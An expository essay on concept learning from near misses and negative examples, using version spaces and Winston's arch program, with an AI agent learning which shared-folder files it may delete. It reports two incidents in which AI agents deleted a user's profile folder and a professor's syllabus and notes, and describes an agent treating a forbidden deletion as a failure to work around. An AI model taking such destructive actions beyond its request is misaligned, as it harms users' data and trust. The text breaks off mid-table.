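# Near misses and negative examples: how they mark the boundary of an intended concept

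## Concepts, examples and boundaries

A negative example is a case that a teacher marks as outside the intended concept. A near miss is a negative example that differs only slightly from a positive one, such as a stool for a child learning the word "chair". Psychologists and computer scientists have studied such examples since the 1950s. Any small set of examples fits many possible concepts, and the learner has to work out where the intended one ends. People who give work to AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer) now face the same difficulty when they try to explain what the agent should leave alone.

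Most of the vocabulary comes from machine learning. An *instance* is a single case that someone can judge to be inside or outside a concept, such as an object, a sentence, or everything an agent did during one task. A *concept* is the set of instances the teacher intends, and its *boundary* separates them from all others. Mitchell's textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* illustrates this with a man called Aldo and the days on which he enjoys his favourite water sport. Each instance is a day, which the learner sees as a list of six attributes such as the sky, the wind and the water temperature. The concept is the set of days on which Aldo enjoys the sport. A day is a *positive example* if the learner is told that Aldo enjoyed the sport that day, and a *negative example* if it is told that he did not.

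A *hypothesis* is a guess at the concept, and the *hypothesis space* is all the concepts the learner can consider. The learner's designer usually fixes that space, often without much thought, by choosing the form hypotheses must take. Aldo's six attributes allow 96 different days, and Mitchell's chosen form allows 973 different hypotheses about them. If the correct concept is not among the 973, the learner cannot reach it, however many examples it sees.

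The experimental study of such tasks began with people. Carl Hovland, a Yale psychologist better known for his research on persuasion, began studying concept learning in the early 1950s. *Carl Iver Hovland*, a memoir by his former student Shepard (1998), lists it as the last of his three main fields, the one he was still working on when he died in 1961. Late in Hovland's career, he, Shepard and Herbert Jenkins ran a study in which people had to learn which of eight figures belonged together. Each figure was square or triangular, large or small, and black or white. The field took its standard task from *A Study of Thinking* (1956), by Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin. An experimenter secretly chooses a combination of values, such as "red and circular", and the participant has to work it out from cards that do or do not fit. McGlynn, in *Selection Strategies in Cooperative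 Group Concept Attainment*, gave a version of the task to groups and found that rules joining values with "and" were the easiest of the kinds he tried. Computer scientists soon became interested too. Young, Plotkin and Linz, in *Analysis of an Extended Concept-Learning Task*, argued that Patrick Winston's well-known program for learning from near misses was an attempt at one of the strategies that Bruner and his co-authors had described.

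### A shared folder and 81 rules

Suppose an AI agent manages a shared folder in which each file has four yes-or-no features: whether it is temporary, whether it is older than 30 days, whether the user owns it, and whether it has a backup. The user wants the agent to delete all temporary files that the user owns, regardless of their age or whether they have backups. The agent has to learn this rule from examples.

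The agent considers rules of one simple form. For each feature, a rule can require a yes, require a no, or ignore the feature. Three options for each of four features give 3^4 = 81 rules, and those 81 are the agent's hypothesis space. With a question mark for "ignore", and the features in the order temporary, older than 30 days, owned by the user, backed up, the intended rule is

(yes, ?, yes, ?)

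and the rule (?, no, ?, yes) would allow the agent to delete any recent file that has a backup, whoever owns it. Mitchell's chapter uses the same format, though it counts one further rule, under which nothing at all qualifies. The 81 leave that rule out, since a user who asks an agent to delete files presumably has at least one file in mind.

This toy example leaves out two things that matter in practice. One is "or", which appears in none of the 81 rules. If a user meant "temporary files, or anything with a backup", the agent could not consider that rule, and would either settle on a wrong one or eliminate all 81.

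The example also takes the features as given. In a real folder, a person or program has to decide whether a file is temporary, and can be wrong. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, relayed the account of a developer who had asked the AI model Claude Opus 5 to back up a computer. According to the developer's Reddit post, the agent decided that it had put the backup in the wrong place, mistook the developer's profile folder for the misplaced copy, and deleted it. The rule "temporary and owned by the user" would not have prevented this, because the folder did belong to the user and the agent had classified it as temporary. Examples can correct a wrong rule, but an agent with the right rule still has to identify the features correctly.

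### Why positive examples leave a request open

Suppose the user starts by approving files for deletion, and the first is `cache.tmp`, which is temporary, old, backed up and the user's own. This approval is consistent with the intended rule, with a much stricter rule that requires all four features, and with the rule "delete everything".

Next the user approves `export.tmp`, a temporary file of the user's own that dates from this morning and has no backup. That helps a good deal. Any rule that requires old files is now out, and so is any rule that requires a backup. But look at what still fits both approvals besides the intended rule:

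- (yes, ?, ?, ?), "delete anything temporary", which would include a colleague's temporary files
- (?, ?, yes, ?), "delete anything the user owns", which would include the user's thesis
- (?, ?, ?, ?), "delete everything"

No number of further approvals will remove any of these, because of how the rules relate to one another. One rule is *more general than* another, or broader, if every instance that satisfies the second also satisfies the first, and the first allows at least one more instance. "Temporary" is more general than "temporary and owned by the user", because it also covers temporary files that the user doesn't own. Dropping a requirement from a rule of this form always gives a broader rule.

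(Usage varies a little. *Version-Space Learning*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, defines the relation by implication, which comes to the same thing except that every hypothesis then counts as more general than itself. Mitchell keeps a separate term for the version that allows equality.)

For many pairs of rules, neither is broader than the other. "Temporary" and "owned by the user" overlap, but each covers files that the other excludes. The rules are therefore only partially ordered. "Delete everything" is the broadest and rules that fix all four features are the narrowest, but many of the rules in between can't be ranked against each other.

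Positive examples can show that a rule is too narrow, but not that it is too broad. A rule broader than the intended concept contains the whole concept, and therefore every positive example of it. No positive example can conflict with such a rule, however many examples the user supplies and however cleverly they choose them.

For this agent, a rule that is too broad is worse than one that is too narrow. The broad rule destroys a colleague's work, while the narrow one leaves some clutter in the folder, which the user will notice and can fix in a minute.

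An agent could be cautious and adopt the narrowest rule that fits the examples, but it would not know whether other rules fit too. Mitchell describes an algorithm that works this way. In the folder, it would find the right rule after the two approvals above, but the agent would have no grounds for knowing that the rule was right. If the user had meant "anything temporary", the same approvals would have led to the same rule, which would then be wrong. A single refusal can rule out broader rules, which the approvals cannot do. Once the user tells the agent to leave one colleague's temporary file alone, the agent can reject both "delete anything temporary" and "delete everything".

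### Near misses, far misses and near hits

Some negative examples are much more informative to the learner than others. Here are the two approved files again, with three that the user has told the agent to leave alone.

| File | Temporary | Older than 30 days | Owned by the user | Backed up | May the agent delete it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `cache.tmp` | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `export.tmp` | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
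| `team.tmp` | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| `thesis.doc` | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| `budget.xls` | no | no | no | no | no |

`team.tmp` and `cache.tmp` differ only in who owns them, but the agent may delete `cache.tmp` and not `team.tmp`. That makes `team.tmp` a *near miss*, a negative example that differs from a positive one in one or very few features. `thesis.doc` is another, because it differs from `cache.tmp` only in not being temporary. `budget.xls` is a *far miss*, which differs from `cache.tmp` in all four features. The user is right to protect it, but the agent can't tell from that comparison whether the reason is the file's age, its owner, the missing backup, or the fact that somebody is still using it.

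How near a negative example is depends on which positive example it is compared with. The budget differs from `export.tmp` in only two features.

A *near hit* is a positive example that lies just inside the boundary and looks as if it might be excluded. For example, a careful agent might hesitate to delete `export.tmp`, which is a few hours old and has no backup, but the user's approval establishes that this kind of file can be deleted. Near hits keep the learner from drawing the boundary too tightly, while near misses keep it from being too wide.

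The near miss goes back to Winston's 1970 work, and the usual illustration is his toy arch, two upright blocks with a third across the top. Rabold, Siebers and Schmid (2021), in *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming*, contrast two structures that are not arches: a tower of cubes, which is a far miss, and two touching pillars with a roof, which is a near miss because it lacks only the gap between the pillars.

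Later papers differ on how similar a negative example must be to a positive one to count as a near miss. *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses* (2015) gives the strict ideal, a negative example with just one difference from a positive one. *Explaining with Attribute-based and Relational Near Misses* (2023), which distinguishes facial expressions of pain from those of disgust, ranks the available examples of the other class by similarity and takes the most similar. This is practical, but if the collection is poor, even the most similar example may not be similar at all.

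Even "one difference" depends on how somebody has chosen to describe the instances. Rabold and his co-authors work through the concept "grandfather", which they define as a male parent of a parent. Changing "male" to "female" gives a grandmother, and that is plainly one change. Turning the relation round gives a grandson, which also seems like one change, but in their notation "parent" occurs twice and both occurrences have to become "child". They conclude that what counts as a minimal change depends on the subject matter, and they let the user of their program specify it. The four features of the folder hide this problem, because somebody has already decided what the features are. (One of the domains on which they demonstrate their method happens to be file management.)

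"Near hit" has a less settled meaning than "near miss". *Explainable Lifelong Stream Learning Based on "Glocal" Pairwise Fusion* (2023) uses it for training images that explain an image classifier's decision. These near hits come from the second-best match to the image being classified, and they don't need to look like exceptions. `export.tmp` illustrates the sense that matters for marking a boundary.

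### What a negative label can mean for an agent

Every label in the table means that the agent must not delete this file. But people who supervise agents often judge a whole run, which is everything the agent did between the request and the end of the task. A "no" on a whole run is much harder to interpret.

It may mean that the run failed. For example, the agent tries to delete `cache.tmp` but can't because another program has the file open. The attempt was fine, and the agent should find another way to delete the file.

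A negative example may mean that the agent did something forbidden. Suppose the agent successfully deletes `team.tmp`. It should have left the file alone, even if deleting it would get the job done, rather than look for another way.

A negative example may also mean only that the action was not what the user asked for. Suppose a user wanted temporary files deleted, and the agent packed them into an archive instead. The user doesn't object to archives in general and may ask for one later.

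These are in effect labels for three different concepts: the runs that succeed, the runs that the user permits, and the runs that match the request. A run can easily fall under one and not another. If an agent mistakes "failed" for "forbidden", it will stop deleting files that it is allowed to delete, which is a nuisance. Mistaking "forbidden" for "failed" is more serious, because the agent will then look for a more reliable way to delete the colleague's file.

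A real incident can be a negative example in more than one sense. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware reported, in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, that William Baude of the University of Chicago had asked Claude to renumber some pages and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. He later recovered them through Dropbox. The deletion was certainly not what he had asked for. Most people would add that the agent should have treated it as forbidden, at least without checking with him first. A developer measuring performance on page numbering might also record the run as a failure. If the learner receives only the record of the run and the label "bad", any of these three readings fits, and each would lead the agent to act differently the next time a professor asks it to tidy up a folder.

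## How negative examples eliminate hypotheses

Suppose the user has explained that a "no" always means the agent must not delete files of that kind. The agent can then learn by elimination. It starts with all 81 rules and crosses out each one that gives the wrong answer about a file the user has labelled. The remaining rules form the *version space*, the set of hypotheses that agree with every labelled example so far.

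The computer scientist Tom Mitchell introduced version spaces in work published in 1977 and 1982. He and his colleagues used them to find regularities in chemical mass spectroscopy data and to learn rules for guiding a search.

An agent can cross rules off a list when there are only 81 of them. With 40 yes-or-no features there would be 3^40 rules, roughly 12 billion billion, which is too many for any agent to list. Mitchell's algorithm, *candidate elimination*, gets the same result by storing only the boundaries of the version space.

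### The two boundaries

One edge is the specific boundary, S, which holds the narrowest rules that fit all the examples. The other is the general boundary, G, which holds the broadest. *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* gives a theorem that a rule belongs to the version space exactly when it is at least as broad as some rule in S and no broader than some rule in G. Half of the proof is short. A rule that meets both conditions covers every approved file, because the rule in S already does, and it covers no refused file, because the rule in G covers none.

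When the user gives a positive example by approving a file that S does not cover, the algorithm broadens S just enough to cover it. For the folder's rules, this means dropping every requirement that the file fails. The algorithm also removes any rule in G that would have forbidden the file.

Negative examples narrow the rules in G. When the user refuses a file that a rule in G covers, the algorithm replaces that rule with versions narrowed just enough to exclude the file, each with one added requirement. It keeps only the versions that are still at least as broad as S, and drops any that are narrower than another rule in G. It also removes any rule in S that covers the refused file.

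When S and G narrow to the same single rule, the learner has identified the concept. If no rule is left between them, either some labels are wrong or the rules being considered don't include the concept.

### The folder, one file at a time

Here is the algorithm applied to four of the files from the earlier table, with the features in the same order: temporary, older than 30 days, owned by the user, and backed up.

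| Example | S | G | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | the 16 rules that fix every feature | (?, ?, ?, ?) | 81 |
| `cache.tmp`, approved | (yes, yes, yes, yes) | (?, ?, ?, ?) | 16 |
| `export.tmp`, approved | (yes, ?, yes, ?) | (?, ?, ?, ?) | 4 |
| `team.tmp`, refused | (yes, ?, yes, ?) | (?, ?, yes, ?) | 2 |
| `thesis.doc`, refused | (yes, ?, yes, ?) | (yes, ?, yes, ?) | 1 |

`cache.tmp` has the value "yes" for all four features, so a rule that permits its deletion can't require "no" for any of them. For each feature, the rule can either require "yes" or ignore the feature, which leaves 2^4 = 16 possible rules.

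With `export.tmp`, S drops two requirements, which leaves the intended rule and the three broader ones listed earlier.

The first refusal makes G more specific, because "delete everything" covers `team.tmp`. Adding any one of four requirements would exclude that file: that a file not be temporary, that it be recent, that the user own it, or that it not be backed up. Three of these would also exclude `cache.tmp`, which the user has approved, so only "owned by the user" is left. The algorithm can eliminate the other three by comparing them with S, which summarizes everything the positive examples have established, so it doesn't have to look up `cache.tmp` itself.

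`thesis.doc` belongs to the user, so G has to narrow once more. The only addition that S allows is "temporary", and the boundaries meet.

The order of the examples doesn't affect which rules remain at the end, but it greatly affects how many remain after each example. A single refusal contradicts exactly 16 of the 81 rules, because a rule covers the file only if, for each feature, it requires the file's actual value or ignores the feature. If the user had started with the two refusals, `team.tmp` would have cut the 81 rules to 65, and `thesis.doc` would have cut those to 53. G would have split into four rules, among them "delete anything recent" and "delete anything without a backup". Approving `cache.tmp` would then have cut the 53 rules to 4. In lecture slides from the University of Auckland, Mitchell's water-sport example starts with a bad day for the sport, and G immediately splits into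 seven rules.

*Focussing*, a closely related method, moves a lower and an upper bound towards each other and sometimes has to undo a step. In an Edinburgh analysis, Young and colleagues similarly argued that it never has to undo a step if all the positive examples come first.

### How much a miss removes

A user's refusal of a file can eliminate many hypotheses or almost none, depending on how far the file is from the ones the user has approved.

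Say there are n yes-or-no features and the learner has seen one positive example. It has 2^n rules left, since each feature is either required to match that example or ignored. Now a negative example arrives that differs from the positive one in d features. A surviving rule wrongly covers it only if the rule ignores all d of those features. The other n − d features are free, with two options each, so the negative example removes

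2^(n−d) of the 2^n rules,

which is a fraction of 1/2^d. For the folder, after `cache.tmp`:

| Features in which the refused file differs | Rules removed | Rules left of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 2 | 14 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 |

`team.tmp` is in the first row and `budget.xls` is in the last. Refusing `budget.xls` eliminates only the rule "delete everything". Even if the user refused a hundred more files of the same kind, the agent would still have 15 rules.

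The gap widens quickly as the number of features grows. With 20 features, one positive example leaves 1,048,576 rules. A near miss then removes half of them, while a file that differs in all 20 features still removes only one rule.

If the user instead *approves* deleting a file that differs from `cache.tmp` in d features, the surviving rules are exactly the ones a refusal would have removed. Approving the deletion of the budget would therefore leave the agent with only the rule "delete everything". The agent learns a great deal from a yes on a very different file, but almost nothing from a no.

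These numbers give all 16 rules equal weight, but some rules matter more to a user than others. "Delete everything" is the most destructive, so a far miss that removes only that rule is still useful. Distance also changes as the learner sees more examples. A recent document of the user's own, not temporary and with no backup, differs from `cache.tmp` in three features. Once `export.tmp` has shown that age and backups don't matter, the document fails only one of the requirements left in S, and refusing it would remove half of the remaining rules. The share of the remaining rules that a refusal removes depends on how many requirements in S the refused file fails.

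### Acting before the boundaries meet

An agent can decide whether to delete some files before it has narrowed the version space to one rule. If a file satisfies S, every rule in the version space permits its deletion, and if it satisfies no rule in G, every rule forbids it. In both cases, the answer is as certain as if the agent had finished learning.

After the `team.tmp` example, for instance, the rules "owned by the user" and "temporary and owned by the user" remained. Under both, the user's temporary files may be deleted and colleagues' files must be kept. The rules differ only on the user's other files, which include the thesis.

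The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* has a similar example, in which a program learns which articles a person reads from four yes-or-no features. After five articles, only two possible rules remain, "crime" and "crime that isn't local". The program can then predict whether the person will read any article except a local crime story.

Until the user refuses something, G contains only "delete everything", so the agent can be sure that some files may be deleted but not that any file is off limits.

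Mitchell suggests taking a vote among the surviving rules when they disagree about a file. If every rule was equally probable at the start, the share of surviving rules that permit a deletion is the probability that the user would permit it. For the thesis, this probability is one half, which is a weak basis for deciding whether to delete such an important file.

### When G splits

S stays small in the folder. For rules that only join requirements with "and", S never holds more than one rule once the learner has seen a positive example. But G can grow exponentially with the number of examples, even for these rules, as Haussler showed in 1988 and recalls in *Learning Conjunctive Concepts in Structural Domains* (1989).

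G grows only when a miss differs from the accepted example in more than one feature. If we start again from `cache.tmp` and the user refuses a file that is neither temporary nor old but is otherwise the same, either feature could be the reason, so G splits into "temporary" and "older than 30 days". If the user next refuses a file that differs from `cache.tmp` only in being neither the user's own nor backed up, each rule splits again, giving G four rules. With 40 features split into 20 such pairs, 21 examples (one accepted and 20 refused) would leave G with 2^20 rules, over a million.

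A near miss leaves only one requirement to add to exclude it. Smith and Rosenbloom (1990) built an algorithm on this fact in *Incremental Non-Backtracking Focusing*. They proved that if a set of examples is enough to identify a concept, the positive examples and near misses in it are enough on their own. The proof covers features whose values form a hierarchy, the simplest being yes-or-no features. The storage the algorithm needs grows only with the number of negative examples times the number of features.

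The folder example shows why the result holds. If the examples identify the rule "temporary and owned by the user", they must rule out the broader rule "owned by the user". Some refused file must therefore belong to the user but not be temporary, so it fails exactly one requirement of the correct rule. Likewise, another refused file must be temporary but not belong to the user. The learner needs only these two refusals, though it may not know which ones they are until it has seen the positive examples.

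A learner can also avoid computing G. In *Polynomial-Time Learning with Version Spaces*, Hirsh (1992) keeps only S and a list of the negative examples. A rule survives if it is at least as broad as S and covers nothing on the list. In *Version Spaces Without Boundary Sets*, Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt (1997) drop both boundaries and instead check whether any hypothesis fits a given set of labelled examples. An agent can use this check to find out whether every surviving rule permits deleting a new file. It adds the file to its examples with the label "no", and if no hypothesis fits any longer, every surviving rule must permit the deletion.

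Haussler showed that deciding whether any rule made of conditions joined by "and" fits the examples is NP-complete, even for scenes of just two objects, each with yes-or-no features. This means that no known method is fast in every case.

### One wrong label

Everything so far assumes that the user never mislabels a file. Candidate elimination never restores a rule it has removed, so one mislabeled file can permanently eliminate the correct rule.

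Suppose the user approves deleting `cache.tmp` and `export.tmp`, then approves `team.tmp` by mistake, and then correctly refuses `thesis.doc`. The mistaken approval generalizes S to "delete anything temporary", and the refusal narrows G to the same rule. Because S and G now match, the agent concludes that it has finished learning, but its rule will delete every temporary file that the user's colleagues have in the folder. The error is detected only when the user refuses to delete one of those files, which leaves the version space empty.

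An empty version space is at least a warning. But it does not tell the agent which label was wrong.

The obvious way to handle wrong labels is to tolerate some contradictions. Mitchell's chapter mentions a 1979 extension that handles a fixed number of wrong labels, chosen in advance. The simplest version of this idea keeps every rule that contradicts at most that many examples, but this leaves more rules to choose between. In the folder example, exactly one rule fits when all four files are labelled correctly. If the agent allows for one wrong label, it has to keep 18 rules, including "anything temporary" and "anything the user owns", which each contradict just one refusal. To eliminate these two, the user would have to refuse a second file of each kind.

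*Generalizing Version Spaces* (Hirsh, 1994) describes a more flexible scheme, in which each piece of information gets a separate version space and the learner keeps the rules common to all of them. This lets the learner use inexact examples. If a file's recorded age may be off by a day, the learner can keep any rule that gives the right answer for some age within a day of the recorded one. The scheme can also use ambiguous examples and background knowledge.

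A learner can also give up on finding the exact rule. In "probably approximately correct" learning, the learner draws its examples at random and aims for a rule that will seldom be wrong about further random cases. Haussler showed that with a reasonably large sample, any rule that fits all but a small fraction of the examples is very likely to meet this aim, so the learner can tolerate an occasional wrong label.

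A low error rate may be the wrong target, though, for an agent with permission to delete files. If colleagues' temporary files make up one file in a hundred, the rule "delete anything temporary" is correct for 99 percent of files but deletes all of the colleagues' temporary files. A random sample will also contain few of these files, so the learner may see hardly any of the near misses that would have corrected its rule.

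### Why the learner has to rule things out in advance

The version space can also become empty when every label is correct. In the earlier case, the user means "temporary files, or anything with a backup". The user approves `export.tmp`, and then some recent photos that have a backup. The narrowest rule that covers both is "any recent file the user owns". Then the user refuses a new essay that has no backup yet. The essay is recent and belongs to the user, so S covers it and no hypothesis remains, which looks to the agent just like a labelling error.

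One could try to fix this by letting the agent consider every possible rule. The four features distinguish 16 kinds of file, and a rule can permit any combination of these kinds, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible rules. The intended rule must be one of them.

The agent can no longer learn anything about files it hasn't seen. After the five labelled files in the earlier table, 2^11 = 2,048 rules remain. For any kind of file the user has not labelled, 1,024 of these rules permit deleting it and 1,024 forbid it, because each rule that permits it has a counterpart that forbids it and is otherwise identical. The agent would need a label for all 16 kinds of file, which would leave nothing to predict. For Aldo and his water sport, the number of possible concepts goes from 973 to 2^96, about 8 × 10^28, with the same result.

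Near misses also lose their advantage when the agent considers all 65,536 rules. Every new example then removes exactly half of the remaining rules, whether or not it is a near miss, and the agent learns nothing about any other kind of file. `team.tmp` was so informative earlier because the agent had assumed that the user's rule was a short list of requirements.

Such assumptions are the learner's *inductive bias*. Mitchell defines it as the smallest set of assumptions that, added to the examples, would make the learner's answers follow logically. Candidate elimination assumes only that the hypothesis space contains the concept. A learner that always adopts the narrowest rule that fits the examples also assumes that every instance is negative unless what it knows implies otherwise.

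Haussler (1986), in *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning*, measures the strength of a bias by the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, the size of the largest set of instances that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. The 81 rules have a dimension of 4, and the unrestricted set of 65,536 has a dimension of 16. A lower dimension means a stronger bias, so the learner needs fewer random examples.

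Bias can also take the form of a preference among the rules that fit. Haussler describes a learner that begins with "everything" and considers only requirements that all the positive examples meet. It adds the one that excludes the most negative examples, and repeats this until every negative example is excluded. When a short rule is correct and there are many features to choose from, this learner needs far fewer examples than one that always takes the narrowest rule. But it adds only enough requirements to exclude the negative examples it has seen. If it sees the two approvals from the folder and the budget as the only refusal, it stops after one requirement. It will settle on either "temporary", and delete the colleague's file, or "owned by the user", and delete the thesis.

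## How a near miss isolates the feature that matters

In the folder, a near miss was informative because only one feature could explain the refusal. That feature was easy to find because each file was a list of four yes-or-no answers. Many things people want to teach don't come as lists. An arch, for example, is several blocks in a certain arrangement, and a learner has to match the blocks in one structure to those in another before it can find how the structures differ. Patrick Winston wrote a program that did this for his 1970 MIT thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, and described it again in a 1975 book chapter.

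### Learning "arch" from four scenes

Minsky and Papert (1971), in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, describe a lesson in which the program learns what an arch is. The first scene is an arch made of two upright bricks with a third lying across them. The program turns the scene into a network, in which each block is a node and labelled links record that one block supports another, touches it or stands to its left. It stores this network under the name "arch". Because the links record only relative positions, two arches that look quite different can have the same network.

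So far, the network describes one particular arch and doesn't indicate which of its features an arch needs.

In the second scene, the two uprights touch. The program compares the new network with those it has stored, which include tables and towers, and finds that the arch is the closest match. It also builds a description of the difference, which is the contact between the uprights. The teacher then tells the program that this is not an arch, so it has to change its description until the new structure no longer fits. It does this by adding a "must not" link, which forbids the uprights to touch. (Minsky and Papert call this a "rejection pointer".)

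In the third scene, the uprights no longer support the top block, and the teacher again says that this is not an arch. The network already recorded that the uprights supported the top, but no earlier scene had shown that this was essential. The program now strengthens "supports" to "must support".

The fourth scene is an arch with a wedge on top instead of a brick, so the program has to widen its description. The most cautious change would be to allow "a brick or a wedge", but Winston's program uses the smallest class in its memory that contains both, which is "prism". If the new top had been a pyramid, the smallest class would have been "object", which includes every block.

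After these four scenes, the program's arch is a prism resting on two upright blocks that don't touch.

How far the program widens a description depends on which classes it already has. Minsky and Papert describe a similar lesson about columns, in which the program is given a stack of three blocks and later one of four. The only class in its memory that contains both three and four is "integer", so it widens the description to allow any number of blocks. That happens to be reasonable, but if the program also had a class of small integers, it could have used that instead.

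### What the teacher has to get right

Winston's program can learn from a positive example that differs from its description in many ways, because it can relax the description at each difference. Porter (1983), in *A Survey of Induction Algorithms for Machine Learning*, explains that the program's negative examples have to be near misses, since a far miss doesn't show which difference made it a negative example.

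Even careful teachers produce scenes with more than one difference. The third scene above breaks two support links, one for each upright. When the program finds several differences, it ranks them and acts on the most prominent. Minsky and Papert say that support and contact should rank above colour and shape when the subject is building with blocks, and that other subjects may need a different ranking. Suppose the teacher pushed the uprights together and also replaced the top brick with a wedge. A program that ranked shape above contact would conclude that an arch needs a brick on top. According to Porter, Winston's program treats its choice as a guess and tries another if later examples contradict it.

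The program keeps only one description at a time and doesn't check each new version against earlier examples. Porter points out that the teacher therefore has to know the program's current description, the description it should end up with, and how it learns. Showing the same examples in a different order can produce a different concept. Minsky and Papert accept this and compare it to how a lesson can go wrong with a child.

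In their Edinburgh critique, Young and colleagues removed the dependence on order by using focussing, which keeps a lower and an upper marker for each feature. For the shape of the top block, "brick" and "wedge" belong to "prism", which belongs to "object". After the learner sees an arch with a brick on top and another with a wedge, the lower marker is at "prism", because the learner can infer that prisms are acceptable. The upper marker is still at "object", because the teacher hasn't rejected any shape. If the teacher then rejects a structure only because it has a pyramid on top, the upper marker moves down to "prism", and the learner knows that the top block must be a prism. In these terms, Winston's change from "supports" to "must support" moves the upper marker down to the lower one.

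This idea proved useful beyond toy blocks. In *An Analytical Comparison of Some Rule-Learning Programs*, Bundy, Silver and Plummer (1985) compared the Edinburgh method with programs that learned rules for betting in poker, solving integrals and producing simple English sentences, and found that it already covered many of the techniques these programs used to correct their rules.

But two markers don't help a learner decide which of several differences mattered. STUDENT, a later program from Winston's group, avoids this problem by not learning from examples with several differences. Barnwell (2018) describes it in *Using Near Misses to Teach Concepts to a Human Intelligence System*, a master's thesis that Winston supervised. STUDENT learns concepts such as revenge from short English sentences. The teacher starts with "Mary's harming Sue leads to Sue's harming Mary". A second example replaces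 Sue with John, so STUDENT infers that anyone can retaliate. A third replaces Mary, so it infers that anyone can do the initial harm. The fourth is a near miss in which the retaliation is accidental, and the teacher says that this isn't revenge.

STUDENT learns from an example only if exactly one change to its current model would account for it. Unlike Winston's program, it applies this restriction to positive examples too.

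Barnwell also describes what he calls a covenant between teacher and student. The teacher should avoid examples with coincidental features, such as a square as the first example of a rectangle, or the word "red" written in red ink. In return, the student can assume that any interesting feature of an example is there for a reason. He acknowledges that STUDENT is likely to learn the wrong concept if the teacher breaks the covenant.

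### Finding near misses among stored examples

A learner can sometimes find the right pair of examples without a teacher. Minsky and Papert imagine a child building arches for a toy car. When the uprights touch, the car can't get through, and the child discovers a near miss by playing.

McLure, Friedman and Forbus (2010), in *Learning concepts from sketches via analogical generalization and near-misses*, built a learning program that searches for near misses among examples it has already seen. People draw the examples, and a separate program converts the drawings into descriptions of objects and their spatial relations. When the learner receives a new positive example, it searches its stored negative examples for a similar one, and vice versa. A quick comparison picks out at most three candidates, then a slower one matches their structure in detail. If the best match is similar enough, the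 learner treats the two examples as a near miss.

These pairs often have several differences, and the program starts by treating them all as relevant. In one case, it compared an arch that had a wedge on top with a structure that had a block on top and touching pillars. Its initial hypothesis required an arch to have a wedge and ruled out any structure with both a block on top and touching pillars. Later it was given an arch with a block on top. It merged the two arches into a more general description and dropped the wedge requirement, which no longer held. The program relies on later positive examples to remove the differences that don't matter.

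McLure and colleagues tested the program on 44 sketches. Twenty-eight showed arches, bridges, triangles, squares, and the bones of arms and legs. The other 16 were decoys that closely resembled arches, triangles or squares. In each of four rounds, the program learned from 33 sketches and classified the other 11, so that it classified every sketch once.

| | Similarity only | With near-miss analysis |
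|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79% | 86% |
| Wrongly accepted | 8 | 2 |
| Wrongly rejected | 1 | 4 |

Total errors on the 44 sketches fell only from nine to six, but the kind of error changed more. The program accepted far fewer decoys but rejected more genuine examples, because some of its requirements were too strict. That would be a good trade for an agent deleting files. But more than a third of the sketches were decoys designed to fool a learner that relies on similarity, so the benefit could be smaller in an ordinary collection.

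A similar search can help a program explain a concept it has already learned. Rabold and colleagues' program makes a minimal change to the rule for "grandfather" and searches a family tree for two people who fit the altered rule. For example, it finds that Jodie is not Kate's grandfather, because Jodie is female. The search works only if the tree contains a suitable relative.

### When the contrast is the closest possible

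Stored examples include near misses only by chance. *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (Mansouri, Simon and colleagues, 2025) studies what a learner could do if it always received the closest possible contrasting example.

In their main model, the learner chooses an instance and asks whether it belongs to the concept (a *membership query*). The reply gives the answer and the closest instance with the opposite label. The learner eliminates every hypothesis that gets either label wrong, or under which a closer instance would have had the opposite label. If several instances are equally close, the reply may contain any of them, and the results must hold for the least helpful choice.

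The folder example shows how much this extra elimination can achieve. Suppose for now that, for each feature, a rule can either require a "yes" or ignore the feature, but can't require a "no". That leaves 16 rules. The agent asks about `budget.xls`, which has a "no" for all four features. As before, the refusal alone would eliminate only "delete everything".

This time, the user also describes the file closest to the budget that the agent may delete. Like `export.tmp`, it is a recent temporary file that belongs to the user and has no backup. The two labels alone fit three rules: the file must be temporary, it must belong to the user, or it must be both. If being temporary were enough, the user would have described a colleague's temporary file, which differs from the budget in only one feature. If belonging to the user were enough, the user would have described a non-temporary file of their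 own, which also differs in only one feature. Only "temporary and owned by the user" is left, so the agent has learned the rule from one question.

The budget and `export.tmp` differ in two features, so Winston's program would have had to guess which one mattered. Here the agent can conclude that both matter, because if only one did, a closer contrast would exist.

The same method works for any number of features, m. The learner asks about the instance that has none of the features and receives the closest positive example, which has only the required ones. This takes one question, whereas a learner that receives only yes-or-no answers needs m questions.

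If rules can also require a "no", as in the full set of 81, the agent needs to ask a second question, about a file with a "yes" for every feature. The closest file to this one that the agent may delete has a "no" for exactly the features the rule requires to be "no". Mansouri and colleagues prove that two questions are still enough if the rule may join its conditions with either "and" or "or".

They obtain similar savings for concepts on a continuous scale. Suppose an agent may delete files up to a certain size, somewhere between 0 and 1 gigabyte. With yes-or-no answers it can keep halving the range, which takes about ten questions to find the limit to within a thousandth of a gigabyte. In general, the number of questions grows in proportion to log(1/ε), where ε is the share of instances the learner may still get wrong. With the closest contrast, one question is enough. Whatever size the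 agent asks about, the nearest file on the other side of the limit is right at the limit. (On a continuous scale there may be no single closest point on the other side, so the model allows the reply to be the boundary point itself.)

A concept may also set a lower and an upper limit on each of several measurements, which makes it a rectangle, or a box in more dimensions. Distance is the sum of the differences in all the measurements. The learner first asks about the point where every measurement has its lowest possible value. If that point is outside the box, the closest point inside is the box's lowest corner, because every other point in the box is at least as high in each measurement. Asking about the point with the highest values reveals the opposite corner, so the learner needs two questions however many measurements there are.

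Mansouri and colleagues also consider a weaker kind of help, in which the learner names a distance and receives *any* instance with the opposite label within that distance, or learns that there is none.

| Concept | Yes-or-no answers only | Any contrast within a chosen distance | Closest contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
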